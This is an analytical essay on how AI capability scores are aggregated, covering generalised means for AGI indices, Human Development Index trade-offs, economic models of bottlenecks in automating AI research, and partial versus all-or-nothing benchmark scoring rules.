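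The ratio between the two models' AUCs changes less than either AUC does. With a floor of 1%, GPT-4's AUC rises from 7% to 12% and GPT-5's rises from 24% to 36%, so GPT-5's is still about three times as high. By the plain average, GPT-5 scores about twice as high as GPT-4. GPT-4 has four zeros, and the floor changes its geometric mean even more, from 0.2 to 9.

Strict rules are also more sensitive to which abilities are on the list. Suppose the definition had kept smell as an eleventh ability and GPT-5 had scored zero on it. The arithmetic mean would fall from 58 to 53, while the geometric mean, with the published floor, would fall from 16 to 5. Leaving smell out looks sensible for a system without a body, but when scores are multiplied, such choices can affect the result more than anything the system does.

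### Why from −1 to 1?

Fourati defends his interval, p from −1 to 1, by arguing that the minimum, the strictest option and one outside the interval, is impractical. He calls the interval "moderate" and offers it as an example, not as the only defensible choice. Yet he also finds the means at p = −0.5 and p = −1, both within the interval, excessively punitive for uneven systems.

When a system scores zero on one ability, the left half of the interval adds almost nothing to the AUC. GPT-5's curve is at or near zero for most of that half, and about 97% of the area lies to the right of p = 0. Its AUC is therefore only slightly more than the area on the right divided by the length of the whole interval. The average is 46% from 0 to 1 and 24% from −1 to 1, and it would be 16% from −2 to 1. The description of GPT-5 as "24% coherent" thus mostly reflects the interval Fourati chose. If GPT-5 scored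 30 on memory storage instead of zero, the same three intervals would give 58%, 55% and 53%, and the choice would hardly matter.

The AUC is also an arithmetic mean, taken over rules instead of abilities, so it allows the offsetting it was meant to remove. A high score under a lenient rule makes up for a very low score under a strict one. The hypothetical system with amnesia, which has full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory storage, gets an AUC of 38%, the same as a system that scores 38% on everything. The first system could excel at mathematics but forget every conversation, while the second would do poorly at every task.

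An argument for a particular exponent would need evidence on how far one ability can stand in for another in practice. "A Definition of AGI" describes two such substitutions, which it calls "capability contortions". Developers give models very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) so that working memory can do part of the job of long-term storage. They also connect models to search tools to reduce invented facts. Both help, so abilities can offset one another to some extent. But according to the paper, long context windows are expensive and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and search does not replace a memory of one's own experience. This suggests that how far one ability can make up for another depends on the task. Working memory might replace most of the missing storage in an afternoon's programming but very little of it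 in a month-long project, so no single exponent would suit both.

### Seventeen benchmarks

Fourati also applied his method to 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, using results for four models from 2025. None of the scores is zero, so the floor has no effect. He reports an AUC of 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and finds that its curve stays above the others throughout. The means in this table are calculated from the scores he lists.

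| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 |

The stricter means spread out three models that the plain average puts within about three points of one another, and they move Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.1. The main reason is ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, on which Claude scored 36.2 and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5. In this example the stricter means do what Fourati wants, because someone who wants a model to operate a computer would care about that gap, which the plain average shrinks to two points.

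The geometric and harmonic means also magnify differences that probably mean nothing. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, Claude scored 1.6 and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0. Because the geometric mean depends on ratios, this gap of 0.6 points counts as much as a gap between 94 and 59 on AIME 2025, an easier mathematics contest. In the harmonic mean, the Apex result contributes nearly two thirds of the sum of reciprocals that determines GPT-5.1's score. Few people would call a model incoherent because it solves almost none of the hardest contest problems, since a low score on a test that nearly everyone fails reflects the test's difficulty more than a gap in the model.

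Any rule that punishes low scores has this difficulty, because it requires a low score to indicate a serious weakness on every test. The ten human abilities come closer to meeting that requirement than the benchmarks do, because their scores at least share a reference point, an educated adult. Fourati concedes part of this when he says that no total can express progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability, and that a system with a bottleneck in one of them cannot count as having achieved some fraction of AGI. By that reasoning, a score of 24% on his own measure does not mean that a system is about a quarter of the way to AGI.

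### Was the match with ARC-AGI-2 evidence?

Fourati supports the AUC by comparing it with scores on demanding external tests. In 2025, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Both scores are closer to GPT-5's AUC of 24% than to its average of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and its AUC is 7%. Fourati takes this agreement as a sign that the AUC captures competence across domains more faithfully than the average does.

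He used only two models and matched each to a different benchmark. A percentage on a puzzle set also depends on how hard the puzzles are. If the makers had included more easy ones, GPT-5 might have scored 58%, matching the plain average. His second experiment also contains a counterexample, Gemini 3 Pro, which has an AUC of 67% but scores 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. In that experiment, however, the AUC summarises 17 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2, instead of ten abilities.

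Then the ARC-AGI-2 scores rose. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a March survey of work on these puzzles, still described a steep drop in performance from the first edition to the second and attributed it more to the systems' architecture than to a lack of computing power. In late April, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody has published ability scores for GPT-5.5, so its AUC is unknown. But if it also scored zero on long-term memory storage, its AUC could not exceed 38%, whatever its other scores, and would no longer agree with its ARC-AGI-2 score.

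Reynolds explains such cases using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that many hypotheses fit the same observations but predict different things about the next one. "The AUC tracks general ability" and "the AUC happened to be near some low benchmark scores in 2025" fit Fourati's comparisons equally well, and only results from later models could distinguish them. The survey adds that an ARC-AGI score is evidence of understanding only if something is also known about how the system produced it. A developer can raise the puzzle score without changing memory by building a system that repeatedly checks and revises its answers, as the strongest ones do.

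### Sums, products and the price of a year of life

The same dispute arose over the United Nations' Human Development Index before it arose over AI. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head, each converted to a score between 0 and 1. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. Critics objected that this let higher income fully make up for shorter lives, at the same rate everywhere, and the United Nations Development Programme switched to the geometric mean.

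The switch changed the exchange rate. Since the logarithm of a geometric mean is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, a small change in sᵢ alters it by wᵢ/sᵢ times the change. One point on component i therefore offsets

(wᵢ/sᵢ) / (wⱼ/sⱼ)

points on component j, and a component becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. For GPT-5, with 30 in speed and 100 in mathematics, a point of speed offsets 3.3 points of mathematics, and a point of mathematics offsets 0.3 points of speed.

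The new Human Development Index formula can place a low value on longer life when income is the scarce component. Ravallion (2012) calculated that value in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. Zimbabwe was the poorest country in the index, and income was by far the lowest of its three scores. As he reports in VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, an extra year of life expectancy there was worth $0.51 a year per person, less than 0.3% of average income. A policy that shortened the average life by a year but raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have increased Zimbabwe's score.

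The figure is easy to reconstruct. In 2010 the index set life expectancy to zero at 20 years and income to zero at $163 a year, and it used the logarithm of income. For a country with life expectancy L and income y, the exchange rate above then gives the value of one more year of life as

y × ln(y/163) / (L − 20)

The formula values an extra year of life at roughly 50 cents in Zimbabwe, where income was about $176 and life expectancy about 47 years, and at about $3,700 in a country with an income of $40,000 and a life expectancy of 80 years. Under the old arithmetic mean, an extra year was worth around a tenth of income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe. Switching to a product cut Zimbabwe's figure by a factor of 35. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries, while the value of extra schooling rose to many times its economic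 return.

The reformers had wanted to stop wealth from compensating for short lives. But in the poorest countries their formula gave income more weight and lowered the implied dollar value of a year of life, because a product is most sensitive to whichever component is nearest its zero point. The results also depend on where the designers set that point. If they had set it at $100 of income instead of $163, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $3.70, seven times as much, with no change in the country. GPT-5's geometric mean depends in the same way on what the graders count as zero memory and on how small a number replaces that zero.

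Francisco Rodríguez, replying on behalf of the index, held that the trade-offs were not relevant to it and that calculating them was "incorrect", though this report relies mainly on Ravallion's account of that reply. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion finds this position puzzling because Rodríguez also agreed that the old index was deficient in assuming constant trade-offs. That assumption would not be a flaw if trade-offs were irrelevant.

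A better defence is that an index may describe how countries stand without advising them what to do, and no government would trade a year of its citizens' lives for 52 cents because of a formula. But there is little reason to choose a product over a sum for a purely descriptive index, and a reformer who prefers a product is already judging which exchanges are acceptable. Ravallion (2011) wrote that if the index's makers did believe growth was the overwhelming issue for Zimbabwe, they should argue for that openly rather than leave it as a possibly unintended result of how they built the index.

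Similarly, Fourati rejects the arithmetic mean because he considers its exchange rates unacceptable, but he never says which rates would be acceptable. At a memory score of 1, the geometric mean makes one point of memory worth 100 points of mathematics. An improvement that leaves the score below the floor is worth nothing, because the formula replaces any score below the floor with the floor itself. The 100-to-1 rate may be right for a system that cannot remember the previous day, but someone would have to justify it by explaining what the memory is for.

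### Broad on average or adequate everywhere

The choice of formula depends on what "general" means, which is ambiguous. Fourati takes it to mean adequate in every area, while *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for judging whether AI performance resembles human cognition, takes it to mean broad on average. LAPITHS grades a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of several cognitive domains and uses the plain mean as its measure of generality. Dropping from 1 to 0 in one domain therefore lowers the mean as much as dropping from 1 to 0.5 in two.

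Psychologists have a third meaning, the general factor behind people's correlated test scores. Krakauer points out that the debate about AI has largely ignored it. Such a factor describes a pattern across many people or models, so it cannot show whether a particular system with a particular gap is general.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, leans towards requiring adequate performance on every faculty and avoids a total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties, which overlap only partly with the ten abilities above and include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Evaluators would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report where the system falls in the human distribution on each faculty. Burnell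 and colleagues hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Experiments could test this claim about bottlenecks.

Their profile doesn't get rid of averaging. Each faculty still needs an overall score from many tasks, and the simplest method they mention is to aggregate the results, so a faculty's score could still obscure a failure on some of its tasks. In Fourati's appendix, a weighted geometric mean of the narrow skills lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70 to 19, with a zero for adapting to changing rules. Its score for auditory processing drops from 60 to about 1, with zeros for rhythm, musical judgment and sounding out words. Yet hardly anyone would say that an adult lacks general intelligence because they have no ear for music. A requirement of adequacy in every ability has to stop at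 some level of detail, and neither the theory of abilities nor the algebra determines which.

It also needs a minimum, and setting the minimum at the human median would exclude most humans. Burnell and colleagues describe one profile in which a system is above the human median on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the ten follow a normal distribution and every pair correlates at 0.5, only one adult in eleven is above the median on all of them. Under the same assumptions, about six adults in ten would pass a minimum that excludes only the lowest tenth of people on each faculty. *A Definition of AGI* sets its 100% mark higher still. It describes the mark as mastery across everything tested and more than a college degree would imply, so few well-educated adults would reach it.

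Deafness is a harder case for the strict reading. An adult deaf from birth might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would treat that person much as it treats GPT-5. Yet deaf people clearly have general intelligence. They read, sign, learn and remember, so they can use other abilities to do nearly everything they would have used hearing for. A system without long-term memory can't compensate as easily, because learning a job over several weeks requires remembering what happened in the first week. An exponent applied equally to all ten abilities can't reflect this difference in what else fails when an ability is missing.

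On this evidence, the plain total is a defensible record of how many listed tasks a system can do, provided that the ten scores are reported with it. It does not show that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to general intelligence, and the 24% figure is no better founded. Judging whether a system is general enough would require a short list of abilities that no other ability can replace, and an argument for the minimum score required on each. Long-term memory storage would be a strong candidate for that list, unlike musical judgment.

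## Automating AI research when every stage is needed

People who disagree about what general intelligence is for will also disagree about which abilities it requires. AI research is an easier case, because it has a known purpose and recognisable stages. Researchers choose a question, design experiments, write code, run it on expensive chips, interpret the results and decide what to try next. AI systems are now very good at the coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which discusses what would follow if AI systems could build their own successors, describes agents that write and edit entire files on their own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These gains would mean that AI research is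 nearly automated only if fast coding could make up for slowness in the other stages.

### Output as a mean of inputs

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine into output. A common one, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, is a generalised mean, from the same family that Fourati applied to AGI scores:

Y = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x₁ and x₂ are amounts of two inputs instead of test scores. Economists usually replace the exponent p with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p), which is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs needed to shift the exchange rate between them by 1%. If the elasticity is high, a lab can keep replacing one input with the other at nearly the same rate, but if it is low, each further unit replaced soon requires far more of the other input than the last. Inputs are called substitutes if their elasticity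 is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose research needs only coding and judgement, with equal weights. A lab starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. AI then makes the coding input ten times larger, while judgement stays the same.

| Elasticity | Type of mean | Output with ten times the coding | Output with unlimited coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | Arithmetic | 5.5 | Unlimited |
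| 1 | Geometric | 3.2 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | Harmonic | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | p = −3 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | Minimum | 1 | 1 |

When the elasticity σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however much code AI writes. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 but 512 at 0.9. Showing that two inputs are complements therefore doesn't show that the bottleneck will matter soon.

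The builder of an index can choose p to suit a purpose, but in a production function p describes how a job gets done, so evidence can show that a value is wrong.

### Where the extra code goes

The best evidence on how coding speed affects the output of finished products comes from ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately.

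Developers who had adopted autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent wrote an estimated 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without AI. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues check before accepting). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

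Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort. An elasticity of 0.25 at each stage fits the shrinking gains. If θ is the percentage by which a stage's output initially rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before, unlimited input from that earlier stage can multiply its output by at most

(1 − θ)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

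With σ at 0.25, the limit is 1.26 when θ is 0.5 and only 2.15 when θ is 0.9. In the model, a modest tool for preparing releases could also increase final output more than a powerful tool for writing code, because the release tool's gains pass through fewer stages.

The estimate of 0.25 depends on that model, which holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Other causes could produce some of the same pattern, since AI may write longer code for the same function, or developers may put more into each release. The study also found more new apps in major app stores but no rise in total use during their first three months. It did not establish whether the extra apps were poor or people were slow to find them.

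Internal records from a mid-sized software firm show strain at one of the later stages, code review. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

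The firm did not assign AI tools at random, and other changes affected everyone's output. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He et al. estimate the gain from AI at about 1.46-fold. The doubling of the review load is a count and doesn't depend on that estimate.

### Engineering without judgement

AI research also requires judgement about which ideas deserve an experiment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike those it was built for. For each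 question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and separate credit for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The researchers scored those papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. David Africa, one of the researchers, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

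More engineering capacity would probably not have helped, because both agents used less than half of their model credit. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This case is closest to the fixed-proportions row in the table above.

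Two questions are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software to run the agent, reproduced nearly all the failures, but developers have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also say that nobody knows how much AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising scores on well-defined tasks. Agents do better on well-defined tasks. In CoEvoBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra closed 83% of the gap between the starting agents and the reference systems.

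Even when the goal is to improve a single number, coding may not take up most of the time. METR, which measures AI capabilities, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two of the most active contributors said that most of the human effort had gone into ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small improvements to a version that people had already optimised heavily. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models such agents as robots that help with an apple harvest, to capture the common observation that AI picks the low-hanging fruit.

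### Weak links in the economy

Economists call a task that holds back all the others a weak link. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, is an early version of this idea in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a product needs ten tasks and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole succeeds 35% of the time. Making one task perfect raises this to 39%, and making nine perfect raises it to 90%. Perfecting the tenth then adds ten percentage points, compared with four for the first. Demirer and colleagues list Gans and Goldfarb (2026) among the economists who have studied how automation spreads through such chains of dependent tasks.

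In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the weak-link idea to the whole economy, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for around half of past growth.

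When tasks are weak links, even unlimited progress on one of them can add little to total output. Suppose software accounts for 2% of an economy's output and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. By the ceiling formula above, unlimited software would make that economy only 2% richer. Coding is a much larger part of AI research, so the ceiling there is higher. But Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

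Forecasts based on this reasoning vary widely with the assumed pace of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040. In their fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by that year. Bayesian Investor, expecting automation to come sooner, predicts at least 30% in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks automated next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs, and they call their numbers preliminary.

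### Moving people to the stages that remain

People who expect rapid automation reply that researchers will shift their effort to the bottleneck. The table of elasticities held judgement fixed, but a researcher who no longer has to code can spend more time on judgement. If she used to split her week equally between the two, AI that takes over all the coding doubles her output, even when research needs coding and judgement in fixed proportion. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers will shift their effort this way, but leave it out because it would make their model too hard to solve.

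*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this shift of effort. In its model, research consists of many tasks, AI can do a share α of them with unlimited computing power, and L human researchers do the rest. Research capacity then cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table shows this limit as a multiple of what the same researchers could do without AI.

| Share of tasks automated | Fixed proportions | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 |
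|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |

Dividing this formula by the earlier ceiling, with θ = α, gives L/(1 − α). The factor 1/(1 − α) is the gain per researcher from moving people to the remaining tasks. This gain is large when little human work is left, so two people can both accept that research has weak links and still disagree about whether an explosion of progress is near. However, the formula assumes that people can move freely between tasks, and an excellent programmer may not be good at choosing research questions.

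The software firm did both. More developers became reviewers, but most of the adjustment came from automating review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though this measure of quality misses security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The workaround was expensive. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

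Automating research judgement may be harder. An AI referee that reliably recognised good research could be used to train better research agents. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own AI referee never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of review. But both final papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the referee could recognise good research or would have rejected any paper.

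### Researchers and computing power

Even if AI did all the work of researchers, a lab would still need chips to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well research labour can replace computing power, a property measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, a lab that minimises its costs should use σ% more computing per employee, so they could infer σ from the labs' purchases.

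This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the largest models. This may be the relevant input because researchers need larger experiments to learn about the best models as those models grow. Chips have become cheaper, but each experiment of that size has become more expensive. With this input the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

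The difference matters because of how the model describes progress. The quality of a lab's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

θA^φF^λ

Here θ is a constant, F is the CES combination of labour with computing power or experiments, φ describes whether progress makes further ideas easier or harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. If the elasticity is above 1, runaway progress without additional chips requires φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps F, and runaway progress requires φ > 1. With φ above 1, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to cause runaway progress, which they find fairly implausible.

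Neither estimate is reliable. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu set research computing at one third of training computing for every lab and year. A wrong fraction would not affect the estimates if the true one never changed, but nobody knows whether it did. The low estimate also comes from a regression that controls for training computing, which they had used to calculate research computing, so the regression partly uses a number to explain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

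### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI could speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating with no more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and multiply three effects:

- Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency.
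- A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.
- Each ECI point raises research effort by some percentage, for which they have almost no evidence.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three, expressed as elasticities, exceeds 1. That requires each ECI point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Surveyed Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, so a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

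The paper concludes that the feedback loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and does not rule out that it could become so soon. The fourfold figure is likely too high, and it covers only human tasks, which are one part of research. But the threshold is also uncertain. One estimate quoted in the paper has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate.

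Acceleration could also stop after it has started. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each accounting for half the computing cost, and AI helps improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and then the gains would end. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which speed up work on algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

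The threshold counts all ECI points equally, but a gain in coding can offset a weakness elsewhere in the index. If judgement is the bottleneck, a point gained through better coding will add less research effort than a point gained through better judgement. The relation between the index and research speed could therefore change even if Epoch AI calculates the index the same way.

### What an index would have to measure

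An index of how close AI research is to automation would need separate results for choosing questions, designing experiments, coding, running experiments and judging results. For each stage, it should report how much human time is still needed, including time spent checking and repairing the AI's work. A coding benchmark that gives full credit for passing automatic tests omits that time. The index would also need some measure of finished research, such as experts' grades in shadow evaluations.

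Combining the stages requires an elasticity, which has to come from evidence about how labs work. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

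Managers' answers about doubling an input would have to be very precise to show how easily one input can replace another. With two equally weighted inputs, doubling one multiplies output by 1.5 if they are perfect substitutes, 1.41 if the elasticity of substitution is 1, 1.33 if it is 0.5, and 1 if the inputs are needed in fixed proportions. A manager's guess could hardly distinguish the first three cases, yet unlimited AI labour would raise output without limit in the first two and at most double it in the third. If managers were asked about a tenfold increase instead, the answers would range from 5.5 for perfect substitutes to 1 for fixed proportions, but few managers have experienced a change that large.

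## Benchmark tasks that score zero when one requirement fails

How far fast coding can make up for poor judgement depends on how labs work and has to be measured. Within a single benchmark task, however, the people who write the marking scheme decide whether meeting some requirements can offset failing others. Tasks modelled on office work usually have many requirements, and AI models often meet most of them. Some benchmarks give credit in proportion to the requirements met, while others give none if the model misses even one.

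### From penalties to all-or-nothing

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, allows a lot of offsetting. Doctors wrote a rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each conversation. The grader adds points for good advice, subtracts points for bad advice, and divides the result by the most points a reply could earn. Suppose a parent asks about a feverish six-year-old. The reply earns 30 of 40 points for covering fluids, rest and warning signs, but loses 8 for suggesting aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. Its score is (30 − 8)/40, or 55%. A harmless but less complete reply that earned 22 points would score the same.

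*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on workflows in simulated business software. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to look up the company's priority policy, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary with both meetings' ID numbers. A program then checks the final state of the software. Shepard and Salimans give credit only if every check succeeds, because "businesses do not want partially completed workflows".

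Artificial Analysis scores the same benchmark more leniently. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the checks into objectives, which the agent has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it meets. Suppose the meeting task has three objectives (the rescheduling mark and the two ID numbers) and one guardrail, that the more important meeting keeps its title. An agent that leaves out one ID number would get 67% under this rule and zero under the original one. An agent that marks both meetings as rescheduled would get zero under either rule.

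The table compares these rules with three others that Artificial Analysis uses.

| Benchmark | What gives a task zero | What can still offset what within the task |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | No single error | Good advice offsets bad advice |
| AutomationBench-AA | Any broken guardrail | One objective offsets another |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Any failed blocking check, or looking up the solution | Non-blocking criteria offset one another, according to their weights |
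| GDP.pdf | Any unmet criterion | Nothing |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Any material hallucination | Nothing for a single judge, but the score averages three judges |

Harvey LAB-AA consists of 120 legal tasks. Three AI judges each pass the work only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric, and the score is the share of judges that pass it, so work passed by two judges gets 67%. A separate check compares the work with its source documents and gives it zero if it contains a material hallucination, which is an invented claim that matters to the result. A rubric lists only the errors its author foresaw, so work could meet every criterion and still contain an invented claim about something the rubric doesn't cover.

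The choice of rule can change a score greatly. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, but Astra met every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of workflows. The other 58.4% received an average credit of 46%, which added 26.9 points to the score. The original rule would have given those workflows zero. Because the benchmark has a 5% weight in the Intelligence Index, partial credit adds 1.3 points to Astra's index score, though it raises competitors' scores too.

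### The arithmetic of meeting every criterion

If a model meets each of a task's n criteria with probability p, independently of the others, the probabilities multiply, as in the O-ring theory:

pass rate = pⁿ

The table shows how quickly this falls as rubrics get longer. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, an average of 12.75 per task. GDP.xlsx, a similar benchmark for spreadsheets, has rubrics of three to 30 criteria.

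| Chance of meeting each criterion | Pass rate with 3 criteria | With 12.75 | With 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 1% | 0.002% |
| 80% | 51% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 26% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 52% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 88% | 74% |

Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that Astra met every criterion in 33.2% of its attempts at GDP.pdf. If the formula held, Astra would meet any single criterion about 92% of the time, since 0.917 to the power 12.75 is 0.332.

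However, the formula does not hold. Surge AI, which built GDP.pdf, published both kinds of score for 11 earlier models, and the table shows seven of them. The last two columns show the results of applying the formula in each direction.

| Model | Tasks passed | Criteria met | Criteria met, inferred from tasks passed | Tasks passed, predicted from criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 76.8% | 90% | 3.4% |
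| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23% | 76.9% | 89% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 73.1% | 87% | 1.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12% | 69.1% | 85% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 8% | 57.0% | 82% | 0.08% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 51.0% | 74% | 0.02% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2% | 40.0% | 74% | 0.001% |

GPT-5.5 met 77% of criteria, not 90%, and passed about seven times as many tasks as the formula predicts. If Astra follows the same pattern, it meets well under 92% of criteria.

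Successes cluster partly because some tasks are much easier than others. A model that met 98% of criteria on 32 of the tasks and 67% on the other 68 would average 77% and pass 25% of tasks, which matches GPT-5.5 almost exactly. Differences in rubric length have a similar effect. A model that meets 80% of criteria passes 11% of tasks if every task has ten criteria, but 18% if half the tasks have five and half have 15, because the pass rate rises more on the short rubrics than it falls on the long ones.

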